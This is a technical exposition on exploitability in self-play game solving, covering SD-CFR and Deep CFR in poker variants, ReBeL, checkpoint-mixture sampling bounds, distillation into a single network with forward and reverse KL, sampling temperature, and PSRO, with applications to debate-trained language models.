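In Leduc hold'em, he measured exploitability, summed over both players, in thousandths of an ante (the forced opening bet) per game. SD-CFR's was lower over five runs, though he shows this only as curves and gives no final figures in the text. The settings favoured Deep CFR, since the networks had more parameters than the game has states, each memory held a million records per player, and he trained the policy networks to convergence. Small networks and scarce data therefore don't fully explain the imitation gap.

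The gap was smaller, at least early in training, in a larger variant of Leduc with 12 card ranks and up to six bets per round. Steinberger believes this is because ordinary Leduc has only three distinguishable cards, so a slight deviation from the right probabilities reveals a lot about a player's hand.

*D2CFR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reimplemented SD-CFR and compared it with OpenSpiel's Deep CFR. In Leduc, SD-CFR was less exploitable after roughly the first 170 of 1,000 iterations. This is weaker evidence about the policy network because the two implementations were separate. The paper's own method, which changes the value network but still trains a policy network, was less exploitable than either. Better value networks can apparently make up for an imitation gap, at least in Leduc.

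For a larger test, Steinberger used 5-flop hold'em, a version of flop hold'em with five shared cards instead of three. The two methods played each other every 30 iterations up to iteration 300, in five runs with 3 million hands per evaluation. SD-CFR won by a sizable margin until the strategy memories filled up at iteration 120, and still won clearly after that. The chart of its winnings has an axis from −10 to 40 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), with 95% confidence intervals of about ±6. For comparison, Steinberger calls 10 mbb/g a good margin between human players in limit Texas hold'em.

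A best response to Deep CFR's policy networks would win at least as much as SD-CFR did, so SD-CFR's average winnings are also a lower bound on half the networks' exploitability. The matches give no such bound for SD-CFR.

To find out where the policy network goes wrong, Steinberger compared the two sets of action probabilities after 180 iterations. At each decision, he added up the absolute differences between them. The sum is 0 when the two sets are identical and 2 when no action has a positive probability in both.

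| Actions before the decision | Betting round | Mean disagreement | Standard deviation | Decisions measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 0.012 | 0.017 | 200,000 |
| 1 | first | 0.013 | 0.018 | 100,000 |
| 2 | second | 0.052 | 0.048 | 80,000 |
| 3 | second | 0.083 | 0.075 | 83,000 |
| 4 | second | 0.113 | 0.109 | 37,000 |
| 5 | second | 0.175 | 0.206 | 5,000 |

A disagreement of 0.175 means that the policy network has moved almost 9% of the probability to the wrong actions. The errors grow with depth, perhaps because deeper information states are more numerous and have fewer records each. At the last depth, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so some states have much larger errors than the average. The opponent in this test played at random, whereas a best response would steer play towards the states where it gains most from the errors.

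SD-CFR also saves storage during training. In 5-flop hold'em, its networks took up 120 MB, compared with about 25 GB for each strategy memory. In deployment, SD-CFR needs more storage, because the strategy memory is no longer necessary and a single policy network takes less than 400 KB. Neither amount matters much for networks of this size, since even 25,000 of them would fit in 10 GB.

### A random iteration of a search

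The same idea works for programs that compute much of their policy during the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, a program for poker and Liar's Dice. ReBeL repeatedly sets up a small game consisting of the next few moves and runs CFR on it, using a neural network to estimate the value of the positions where the small game ends. Each search starts from beliefs about the hidden information, which depend on how both players have acted so far.

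Taking those beliefs from the average policy can make the program easy to exploit. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where any game with scissors counts double, the equilibrium plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Suppose player 2 moves after player 1, without seeing player 1's choice. A search for player 1's policy might give probabilities of 0.4001 for rock, 0.3999 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. If player 2 then searches for the best reply to that policy, it always plays paper, so an opponent who knows how the program works can win by playing scissors.

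ReBeL instead picks one iteration of the search at random and assumes that all players followed that iteration's policy. The resulting reply may well be a single action, which is fine as long as each action comes up with the right probability over many random picks. Brown and colleagues prove that this procedure plays an approximate equilibrium in expectation, with an error that depends on the value network's accuracy and the number of search iterations. Early iterations can be very poor, so they recommend variants such as linear CFR that give them little or no weight.

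ReBeL makes a new random pick in every search. Each search starts from the beliefs that the previous pick implies and computes new policies for that situation, which makes this different from redrawing a checkpoint at every move.

ReBeL never produces its complete mixture explicitly, so Brown and colleagues measured exploitability by averaging the policies from 1,024 playthroughs of Liar's Dice. The halved exploitability was 0.015 with one five-sided die per player, 0.024 with one six-sided die and 0.017 with two three-sided dice. Ordinary CFR on the full game reached 0.001 to 0.002 with the same number of iterations. They describe ReBeL's figures as upper bounds. A finite sample of policies is on average more exploitable than the mixture it comes from, and keeping only some of the checkpoints causes the same problem.

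### Keeping only some of the checkpoints

Brown and colleagues suggest in the Deep CFR paper that a subset of the value networks may be enough for low exploitability, and *DREAM* also allows for a random subset. But when Steinberger tested collections limited to 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 networks in Leduc, using reservoir sampling to choose which to keep, exploitability levelled off and oscillated at every size instead of continuing to fall.

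A short calculation shows why. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, draw $N$ checkpoints independently according to the mixture's weights, and afterwards choose among these $N$ with equal probability before each game. Now fix one of the opponent's $K$ pure strategies, meaning a complete plan with one definite action at every information state. The payoffs of the $N$ checkpoints against this plan are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the expected value of each is the payoff of the full mixture. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their mean falls short of the expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens for at least one of the $K$ plans is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $Ke^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $p$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

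$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/p)}{2N}}.$$

Some pure strategy is always a best response, so with probability at least $1-p$, the player's exploitability rises by at most $\varepsilon$. For $K=10^6$ and $p=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.29 with 100 checkpoints and 0.029 with 10,000. The argument comes from Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, which uses it to show that an equal mixture of $\ln(K)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ well-chosen pure strategies is always within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Althöfer found the same result independently.

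Longer training makes the full average less exploitable, but the formula does not include training length, so the sampling error stays the same unless $N$ grows too. This fits the plateaus in Leduc. The oscillation is also unsurprising, since the reservoir keeps replacing old networks with new ones and each replacement changes the error.

In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, 100 randomly chosen checkpoints lose about 0.08 per game on average to a best response. The bound for $p=0.05$ is 0.29, after doubling because payoffs in this game run from −1 to 1. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals can be much worse than choosing them at random. If a developer saves every third policy, all the saved policies play rock, and the mixture loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. Choosing checkpoints and weights carefully can do better than random selection, and methods that optimise the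 mixture's weights try to do this. In the worst case, though, no choice helps much. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* contains a lower bound that matches Lipton and Young's number up to constant factors.

### Why the bound is almost useless for language

The bound grows only with the logarithm of $K$, but it can still be large because $K$ counts complete plans, and each plan must include a reply to everything the other side might say.

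A debater who makes a single statement of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can choose from about $10^{470}$ statements. If the debater speaks without having heard the other side, each statement is one plan, so $\ln K$ is about 1,080. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 then requires about 54,000 checkpoints, a large but imaginable number. If the debater first reads an opposing statement of the same length, a plan must specify one of $10^{470}$ replies to each of $10^{470}$ statements. $\ln K$ is then about $10^{473}$, and the bound is larger than the entire range of payoffs for any number of checkpoints that could exist.

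A language model may need fewer checkpoints than this, but the formula can't be used to work out how many are enough. It becomes useful again if $K$ counts the opponents on a fixed list instead of all possible opponents. With 1,000 opponents on the list and 1,000 checkpoints, there is a 0.95 probability that the mixture's payoff against every opponent on the list is at most 0.07 below the full mixture's. This guarantee requires the developer to fix the list before drawing the checkpoints, so it doesn't cover an attacker trained against the checkpoints that were kept, such as a best response.

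### What the opponent must not find out

The opponent may know every saved network and its weight. Exploitability is already measured against a best response to the whole mixture, so publishing the mixture doesn't weaken the guarantee. However, the network drawn for each game must stay secret. Brown and colleagues make the same distinction for ReBeL, assuming that everyone knows the players' algorithms but not the outcomes of their random choices.

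In the matching-pennies example, choosing between checkpoints A and B by a fair coin toss each game loses nothing on average as long as the draw is secret. An opponent who knows the draw wins 0.16 per game on average, whichever checkpoint was drawn. In general, a mixture whose draw the opponent knows is as exploitable as its checkpoints are on average, so averaging no longer helps.

Guessing the checkpoint from the player's moves gives the opponent no extra advantage, because a best response to the mixture already takes such inferences into account. But the opponent could gain an advantage from information outside the game, such as a version number in a reply or a response time that differs between checkpoints.

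The draw also has to be fresh for each game. Suppose the player tosses the coin once and then keeps the same checkpoint for a second game. After the first game, the opponent has seen one of three things:

| First game | Probability | Chance that it was A | Opponent's gain in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player stayed out | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| Player entered and picked heads | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.045 |
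| Player entered and picked tails | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.147 |

On average, the opponent gains 0.096 in the second game, which is 60% of what it would gain by knowing the draw. It could identify a language model checkpoint even faster. If two checkpoints differ enough that each token multiplies the odds on the true one by 1.05 on average, 200 tokens multiply them by about 17,000. An opponent with copies of the networks would then know after a single statement which one it was facing. Drawing one checkpoint at random and deploying it permanently is therefore not a substitute for a checkpoint mixture.

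Finally, the player has to keep the drawn checkpoint for the whole game, as the matching-pennies example showed. An online service could accidentally redraw mid-game if it sends each turn of a debate to whichever server is free and the servers hold different checkpoints.

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over many draws. A user who asks a debate-trained model one question gets an answer from one checkpoint, which will occasionally be an early, poor one.

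### Serving a mixture of large models

Storage is no longer trivial when the networks are language models. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints need 14 TB. Disks of that size are affordable, but the drawn checkpoint has to be in the fast memory of the processors that run it. A busy service plays many games at once with different draws, so it must either keep many checkpoints loaded or swap them in and out. It also runs less efficiently, because servers usually process many requests together with the same weights, and requests for different checkpoints can't be combined this way.

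Adapters reduce the problem considerably. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. In the common low-rank form, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the thin matrices contain about 0.4% as many numbers as the original. If most of the model's weights are in matrices like this, each checkpoint takes roughly 0.55 GB, and 100 of them need 55 GB plus one copy of the base model. All games can then share the base model's computations and differ only in the adapter's small contribution.

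Storing each checkpoint as a low-rank adapter is lossless only if self-play trained just the adapter from the beginning. If training changed all the weights, a developer could still approximate each checkpoint's difference from the base model with a low-rank update, but the compressed checkpoints would have somewhat different policies, so the regret from training would no longer determine the exploitability of their mixture.

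Adapters help much less with Steinberger's second method. Computing the exact average probability of the next token requires running every checkpoint on the whole conversation, because the reach weights depend on how likely each checkpoint was to write the player's earlier statements. With 100 checkpoints, each token takes about 100 times as much computation as with one. Playing the game doesn't require this, since secretly drawing one checkpoint per game produces the same behaviour. A developer needs it only to get the average strategy's exact probabilities.

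## Distilling a finished mixture into one network

Serving a checkpoint mixture means keeping every checkpoint ready while the service runs. Distillation replaces this with one more training run. The developer has the finished mixture play many games, trains a single student network to imitate it, and deploys the student. An average-policy network learns by the same kind of imitation, but from data recorded during self-play. In distillation, the mixture no longer changes, so the developer can choose which games to generate and can always generate more.

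For each game, the developer draws one checkpoint per player according to the mixture's weights, and each checkpoint plays that side for the whole game. Every decision adds an information state and the action taken there to the training data, and the developer trains the student network to minimize log loss on these pairs.

The two draws must be independent, so that every checkpoint meets the same mix of opponents. Otherwise even perfect imitation can produce the wrong average, as in the version of matching pennies where the opponent sometimes cancelled the round. A developer who reuses old self-play games to save money can run into this problem, because in those games each checkpoint met only the opponent from its own iteration.

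### If the student is close to the teacher everywhere

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose the total variation distance between the student's strategy and the mixture's average strategy is at most $\varepsilon$ at every information state, and the player makes at most $H$ decisions per game. Then the student's probability of winning against any opponent is at most $H\varepsilon$ lower than the mixture's.

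To see why, imagine the teacher and the student playing two games side by side, with the same opponent and the same luck. If two distributions are within ε of each other, it is possible to draw from both at once so that the draws differ with probability at most ε. As long as the teacher and the student have made the same choices, they are at the same information state, so their next choices differ with probability at most ε. Over $H$ decisions, the probability that the two games ever part is at most $H\varepsilon$, and if they never part, they have the same winner. The argument works for every opponent, including a best response to the student. One player's exploitability, in units of win probability, therefore rises by at most $H\varepsilon$. (If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, the limit is $2H\varepsilon$.)

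For a language model, each token is a decision. With ε = 0.001, a student that writes 300 tokens in a debate can lose up to 0.3 in win probability, so a teacher that wins half its debates against its worst opponent could have a student that wins only a fifth. The exact probability that the student and teacher diverge at some token, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, is slightly lower, at 0.26. To keep the loss below 0.01, the student would have to be within about 0.00003 of the teacher at every token.

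This is a worst case in which every slip loses the game. In a real debate, many of the differences would be harmless synonyms, but the bound counts them the same as concessions that lose the debate.

### The same bound for whole transcripts

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. Let $P$ be the distribution of complete transcripts when the teacher plays some opponent, and $Q$ the distribution when the student plays the same opponent. The probabilities of the opponent's moves appear in both and cancel. What remains is the sum, over the player's decisions in the teacher's games, of the expected divergence at each decision. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between the transcripts, and with it the loss in win probability:

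$$\text{loss}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) over the whole transcript gives a loss of at most 0.1, however long the transcript is. The inequality is best applied to the whole transcript rather than to each token separately. Over 300 tokens, 0.02 nats is only 0.000067 nats per token, but applying the inequality to each token gives a distance of about 0.0058 per token. Those distances add up to 1.7, which doesn't limit a probability because it exceeds 1. Keeping the total divergence small is still a strict requirement. A student that averages 0.01 nats per token accumulates 3 nats over 300 tokens, and the inequality then gives no useful bound.

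A developer can measure this divergence on test games by subtracting the teacher's log loss from the student's. Computing the teacher's log loss requires the exact probability of each transcript under the mixture, so every checkpoint must score every transcript. With 100 checkpoints and 1,000 test games, this takes 100,000 scoring passes, which is practical because a language model can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

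This result holds only for the opponents in the test games. A bound on exploitability requires a similarly small divergence against every opponent, including one trained to exploit the student's mistakes.

### A mistake in one game out of a thousand

Suppose a trick argument comes up in 0.1% of the training games. The teacher answers it correctly, but the student always answers it wrongly and loses. Because the student copies the teacher perfectly everywhere else, its average error is only 0.001 per game, yet an opponent who can force the trick wins every time.

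The log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but not enough to expose this one. If the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of one in a million, each occurrence of the trick adds 13.8 nats to the loss. Because the trick occurs in only about one game in 1,000, the average over all games rises by just 0.014 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the student then loses at most 0.083 against the training opponents. A test on 1,000 new games has a 37% chance of not containing the trick.

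In the side-by-side argument, the two games can diverge only at an information state that the teacher reaches against the same opponent. The error should therefore be averaged over games between the *teacher* and the best response to the student. The student's loss to that best response is at most the expected total error over the decisions in those games. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for games that pay out at every step, which adds another factor of $H$. If the best response visits some states $k$ times as often as the training opponents did, the loss can be up to $k$ times the error measured in training. In the trick argument, $k$ is 1,000 and the training error is 0.001, so the loss can be as high as 1.

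### How much imitation needs the right games

An earlier paper by the same group makes this ratio the centre of its theory. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, study zero-sum Markov games, in which both players see the current state, act at the same time, receive a payoff and move to the next state. Nothing is hidden, which suits a debate with a public transcript better than it suits poker. The teacher is a pair of exact equilibrium policies $(\mu^E,\nu^E)$, and the student is a pair $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ that has seen only games between the two teachers. (If the teacher is only near equilibrium, like a checkpoint mixture, its own exploitability comes on top.) They define the *single policy deviation concentrability coefficient* as

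$$\mathcal C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)=\max_{\mu\in\mathrm{br}(\hat\nu)}\max_s\frac{d^{\mu,\nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}+\max_{\nu\in\mathrm{br}(\hat\mu)}\max_s\frac{d^{\mu^E,\nu}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs when the two named policies play each other, and $\mathrm{br}$ is the set of best responses. Each fraction compares how often the student's best response would take the teacher to a state with how often that state appears in the data.

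After $N$ games, the summed exploitability of plain imitation is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\mathcal C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,\ln^2(2|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

with $|\mathcal S|$ states and at most $|\mathcal A|$ actions per player. The discount factor γ makes later payoffs count for less, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the game's length. If the coefficient doubles, the same guarantee takes four times as many games.

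If the coefficient is infinite, more data may not help. Freihaut and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which every method that learns only from the teacher's games has an expected summed exploitability of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how moves lead from state to state. That knowledge would help if the student could use it to return to familiar positions, but in this game every combination of actions leads to a different unfamiliar one.

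They also suggest that imitation should work when each teacher is the other's only best response, arguing that with unlimited data the coefficient approaches the teacher's own, which is small in that case. A three-state game in their later paper is a counterexample. Player 2 moves first and either ends the game with a payoff of 0 or continues to a final round. In that round, player 1 can pick a safe action that earns 1 whatever player 2 does, or a risky one that earns 0 or −12, depending on player 2's choice. The teacher would always play safe, so a sensible player 2 never continues, and the final round never appears in the data. A student with no records of a state picks at random. Against this student, player 2 continues and makes the choice that turns the risky payoff into −12. Player 1 then expects half of 1 plus half of −12, or −5.5, in a game whose value is 0.

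Continuing is a blunder against the teacher but wins against the student, because equilibrium opponents don't blunder and their games contain no examples of how to punish one. In debate, a student could similarly learn excellent replies to good arguments but have no reliable reply to an absurd one.

Freihaut and colleagues conclude that the coefficient must cover best responses to all possible policies, and call this larger version $\mathcal C_{\max}$. They prove that any method restricted to the teacher's games needs on the order of $\mathcal C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ of them in the worst case. Plain imitation needs on the order of $\mathcal C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, so no other way of fitting the same data can improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$. In the three-state game, they varied how often the final round appeared in the data. When it appeared in all, half or a quarter of the games,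 $\mathcal C_{\max}$ was 1, 2 or 4 respectively, and the student needed that many games on average, because one record of the safe action is enough. The student did not improve when the final round was missing from the data.

These results treat every state separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) extends the theory to games that $d$ features describe well, where the data have to cover the features instead of every state. Apart from logarithms and a constant for the size of the policy's parameters, about $H^5\mathcal C^2d/\varepsilon^2$ games are enough, where $\mathcal C$ is now the coefficient for features. A language model that can refute one false claim can presumably refute many similar ones, so this version is more relevant. But using the bound requires knowing the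 coefficient, and Freihaut and colleagues find even the simpler $\mathcal C_{\max}$ difficult to calculate for a game on a 3×3 grid.

### Why a small imitation error proves so little

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines what a developer can conclude about exploitability from the imitation error alone. It covers games with any number of players and measures exploitability as the most that any one player can gain by deviating.

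If the teacher visits every state and the student matches how often each action occurs in each state, the student plays exactly as the teacher does, and no player can gain by deviating. Both conditions are necessary. Matching only how often states occur is not enough, because different actions can produce the same pattern of visits with very different payoffs. And if the teacher never visits some states, a student can match every statistic of the teacher's games and still fail. In one example of this failure, adapted from earlier work on cooperative games, a deviating player gains $1/(1-\gamma)-1$. With γ = 0.99, that is 99 points, the maximum payoff in the game.

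They also prove that, for two-player games in general, computing the smallest possible gain from deviation compatible with a given imitation error is PPAD-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in such games, for which no efficient method is known. The result has little bearing on debate. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding equilibria when interests are only partly opposed, whereas linear programming efficiently finds equilibria in zero-sum games given as a payoff table.

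The one favourable exception is when every teacher plays a dominant strategy, meaning one that is a best response to everything the other players could do. Then no player can gain more than $2n\varepsilon H^2$ by deviating, where $n$ is the number of players and ε is the average imitation error on the teacher's own games (here without the factor of one half, and at the worst time step). The bound holds because the teacher's policy is itself a best response to the student, so exploiting the student doesn't require any unfamiliar states. Honest argument seems unlikely to be dominant in debate, because a debater who knows that a particular opponent falls for a trick can usually do better by using it.

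Between the two extremes, Bergerault and colleagues add a term $\delta(\varepsilon)$ for how far a best response can shift when the other players' policies change by ε. No bound smaller than the term's maximum holds for every game, even among games where perfect imitation would reproduce an equilibrium. To prove this, they build an example in which the teacher reaches a critical state only at the end of a long chain of moves, so that state has almost no weight in the average error. A student that is wrong only there has a tiny error, but the best response to it differs from the teacher's policy everywhere.

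Rewarding players for randomness makes best responses change more gradually. The paper tests this in a game of tag on a 2×3 grid with γ = 0.8, using 250 imperfect students made by adding noise to the equilibrium. Stronger rewards for randomness generally made $\delta(\varepsilon)$ smaller, but the paper notes that this doesn't necessarily make the students less exploitable. An attacker trained only to win also gets no reward for randomness.

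### Asking the teacher about the right states

A developer who still has the checkpoints is not limited to a fixed set of games. Freihaut and colleagues propose two methods that choose new states during training:

- MAIL-BRO computes a best response to the current student, lets the two play, asks the teacher what it would have done at a state from that game, and corrects the student. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries, and some outside procedure that supplies the best responses.
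- MURMAIL replaces the best response with an adversary whose reward is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's action probabilities. The adversary looks for disagreement, so it doesn't need to know who wins. The cost rises to the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

MAIL-WARM, from their later paper, separates exploration from imitation. For every state and time step, it trains an explorer whose only reward is reaching that state against the teacher. Randomly chosen explorers then play the teacher, and the student imitates the teacher's side of those games. No opponent can then visit a state much more often than the explorers did, except for states that are nearly unreachable. This reduces the number of queries to order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which Freihaut and colleagues prove is the best possible. Halving the permitted exploitability multiplies the queries by 4 with MAIL-WARM,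 by 16 with MAIL-BRO and by 256 with MURMAIL.

They compare imitation, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM in a Gridworld, a race on a 3×3 grid. Two players who can't share a square make 9 × 8 = 72 states, and each player has four actions. The first to reach the corner gets 1 and the other −1. Both start three steps away, so the value is 0. Over 10 runs with different random seeds, the exploitability of plain imitation stayed constant however many records it had. It was lower when the teacher mixed several equilibria, since that teacher visited more states, but it still didn't fall. With both query methods exploitability kept falling, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. (The paper shows the results as curves, without final values.)

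In a seven-state game from the earlier paper, plain imitation learned faster than MURMAIL when the teacher's games covered the important states, but failed when they didn't. These results were averaged over 1,000 runs.

MAIL-WARM is impractical for language as it stands because it trains an explorer for every state. Random opponents would not help much either. If an opponent replaces 1% of its tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular wrong token appears at a given position about once in 5 million games, and a trick argument takes many tokens. Early checkpoints are probably better opponents, since they make the kinds of bad moves that a good player has stopped making. The closest practical equivalent to MAIL-BRO would be to train an attacker against the student, have the mixture play that attacker, add the mixture's replies to the training data, and repeat. A weak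 attacker would leave the same gaps as the original games.

The mixture should play those games itself, with a new checkpoint drawn for each game. If the developer instead takes a position from one of the student's games and samples the next move from a randomly chosen checkpoint, the student learns the plain mean of the checkpoints' probabilities rather than the reach-weighted average. In the matching-pennies example with checkpoints A and B, that mistake loses 0.15 per game. If no checkpoint would ever have made the student's earlier moves, all the reach weights are zero and the average strategy is undefined at that position.

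### Forward and reverse KL

Imitating the teacher's samples with the log loss minimizes the *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $P$ is the teacher and $Q$ the student. This divergence is infinite if the student never does something that the teacher sometimes does, so the student has to keep some probability on the actions of every member of the mixture.

In on-policy distillation of language models, the student writes the text instead, the teacher assigns a probability to each token, and training commonly minimizes the *reverse* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. The student therefore trains in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which may be missing from the teacher's games. However, the reverse divergence penalizes the student only for what it writes, so the penalty for omissions is small. If the student drops part of the mixture's behaviour and keeps the rest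 in proportion, the penalty is $\ln(1/m)$, where $m$ is the share it keeps. Dropping 1% gives a penalty of 0.01 nats. In rock-paper-scissors, a student that never plays scissors and plays rock and paper half the time each has a reverse divergence of 0.41 nats from the equilibrium, and it loses 0.5 per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

Both divergences are zero only when student and teacher are identical, and Pinsker's inequality holds for both. The choice therefore matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Take the game in which a player picks left or right twice, forgets the first pick, and wins only if the picks agree and the opponent guesses the wrong side. A mixture of "left both times" and "right both times" breaks even. A student that chooses each pick independently can't copy it:

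| Policy | What it does | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | same side twice, side chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best student by forward KL | tosses a coin at each pick | 0.69 | infinite | −0.5 |
| Best student by reverse KL | always left (or always right) | infinite | 0.69 | −1 |

The forward student sometimes mixes two plans into one that no checkpoint would play. The reverse student always plays a coherent plan, but an opponent who knows it wins every game. In debate, the forward student might start an argument in one checkpoint's style and finish it in another's, while the reverse student might always make the same case. Which error is worse depends on how harshly the judge treats incoherence and how much the debater gains from being unpredictable. The loss of variety is more worrying here because the equilibrium guarantee is about opponents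 who know the policy.

Reverse KL also makes it harder to use a mixture as the teacher. With forward KL, the developer can draw one checkpoint per game and train on its moves, and the student learns the correct average. If the developer draws one checkpoint per game to *score* the student's moves under reverse KL, the student learns the normalized geometric mean of the checkpoints' probabilities. For checkpoints A and B, that policy enters 46% of the time, then plays heads with probability 0.71, and loses 0.19 per game, more than either checkpoint alone. To avoid this, the developer has to score every transcript with all the checkpoints and calculate the exact average.

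The direction of the divergence and the source of the games are separate choices. A developer can let the student play the games and minimize the forward divergence at each token, using the teacher's full probabilities. The student then trains on the situations its own play reaches, and the loss strongly penalizes it for dropping anything the teacher does there. It still sees only the arguments its training opponents make, so this method doesn't replace the attacker.

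### Temperature

Even a perfect student can lose the guarantee at deployment if the sampling temperature changes its policy. Language models usually generate text with a temperature $\tau$, which replaces each probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, lower values favour the most likely options, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding).

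In the version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock scores 2 points, the equilibrium plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Lowering the temperature makes paper more frequent, and an opponent who always plays scissors takes advantage:

| Temperature | Probability of paper | Loss per game to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
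| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The changes add up over a long text. At a temperature of 0.7, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 shifts to about 0.96 and 0.04. This is a total variation distance of 0.058 at a single token, 58 times the ε in the 300-token example. A filter that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, can also move the policy by almost 0.05 at every token.

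A developer may still have good reason to use a low temperature. If 60% of the mixture's one-word answers to a question are "yes", greedy decoding always answers "yes". This is a weighted majority vote among the checkpoints, and it may well be right more often than a random draw. Heinrich and Silver's poker program also lost less against a strong opponent when it always took its most likely action. But the guarantee covers the policy that samples at temperature 1, so exploitability should be measured with the deployed model's decoding settings.

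## Populations of policies and the single network taken from them

A checkpoint mixture contains the policies that training passed through, usually weighted by a fixed schedule. Population methods instead train each new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones and calculate the mixture's weights from games between the policies. The standard framework is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO also outputs a mixture, so a developer who wants one network still has to make it from the population. Simply taking the newest policy is unreliable, because it can be as exploitable as any policy in the game.

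### How PSRO builds a population

PSRO starts with one policy per player, typically one that moves at random. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. The program fills in a payoff table. The rows are player 1's policies, the columns are player 2's, and each entry is the average payoff when the two play each other, estimated from simulated games.
2. A meta-strategy solver treats the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy. It returns a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over that player's policies. Usually this is an equilibrium of the small game, which linear programming finds quickly.
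3. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against the opponent's meta-strategy. The opponent draws one of its policies before each game and keeps it to the end. The result is an approximate best response, and it joins the population.

The loop stops when neither player's new policy earns more than that player's current meta-strategy. The developer then has a set of networks, each with a probability, and can play them like a checkpoint mixture, secretly drawing one network for each game.

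Going from $K$ to $K+1$ policies per player adds only $2K+1$ entries to the table, but each entry is a noisy estimate. With 1,000 games per entry, scored 1 or −1, the standard error is about 0.03. If every entry is within ε of its true value, a meta-strategy that is an exact equilibrium of the estimated table has a summed exploitability of at most 2ε against opponents from the population.

Several older algorithms are special cases of PSRO with different solvers. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the chain of best responses that cycled in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play. An equilibrium solver with exact best responses gives double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003. Lanctot and colleagues also tried solvers that give every policy a small minimum probability, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents doesn't learn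 to handle the situations those opponents avoid.

Here is double oracle in rock-paper-scissors, starting from a policy that always plays rock. Exploitability is for one player, in points per game.

| Policies found | Meta-strategy | Its exploitability | Newest policy | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | 1 | rock | 1 |
| rock, paper | paper | 1 | paper | 1 |
| rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | scissors | 1 |

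When the population contains only rock and paper, always playing paper is an equilibrium of the game restricted to those two policies, but it loses every game to scissors. Once scissors is added, playing each policy one-third of the time is unexploitable, but the newest network, which plays scissors, still loses every game to rock. More training against this mixture wouldn't help, because every policy earns exactly 0 against it, which gives reinforcement learning no signal favoring one policy over another.

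In any zero-sum game, every policy with positive weight in an equilibrium is a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so being a best response to that strategy doesn't make a policy hard to exploit.

The solver does improve on plain averaging. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock scores 2 points, the three policies appear in the same order, and the solver finds the equilibrium, which differs from their uniform average.

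### Stopping early

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) stress in their survey, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, that a game model built from simulations typically covers only some of the possible strategies. In large games PSRO usually stops because the budget has run out, so the quality of its mixture before convergence matters.

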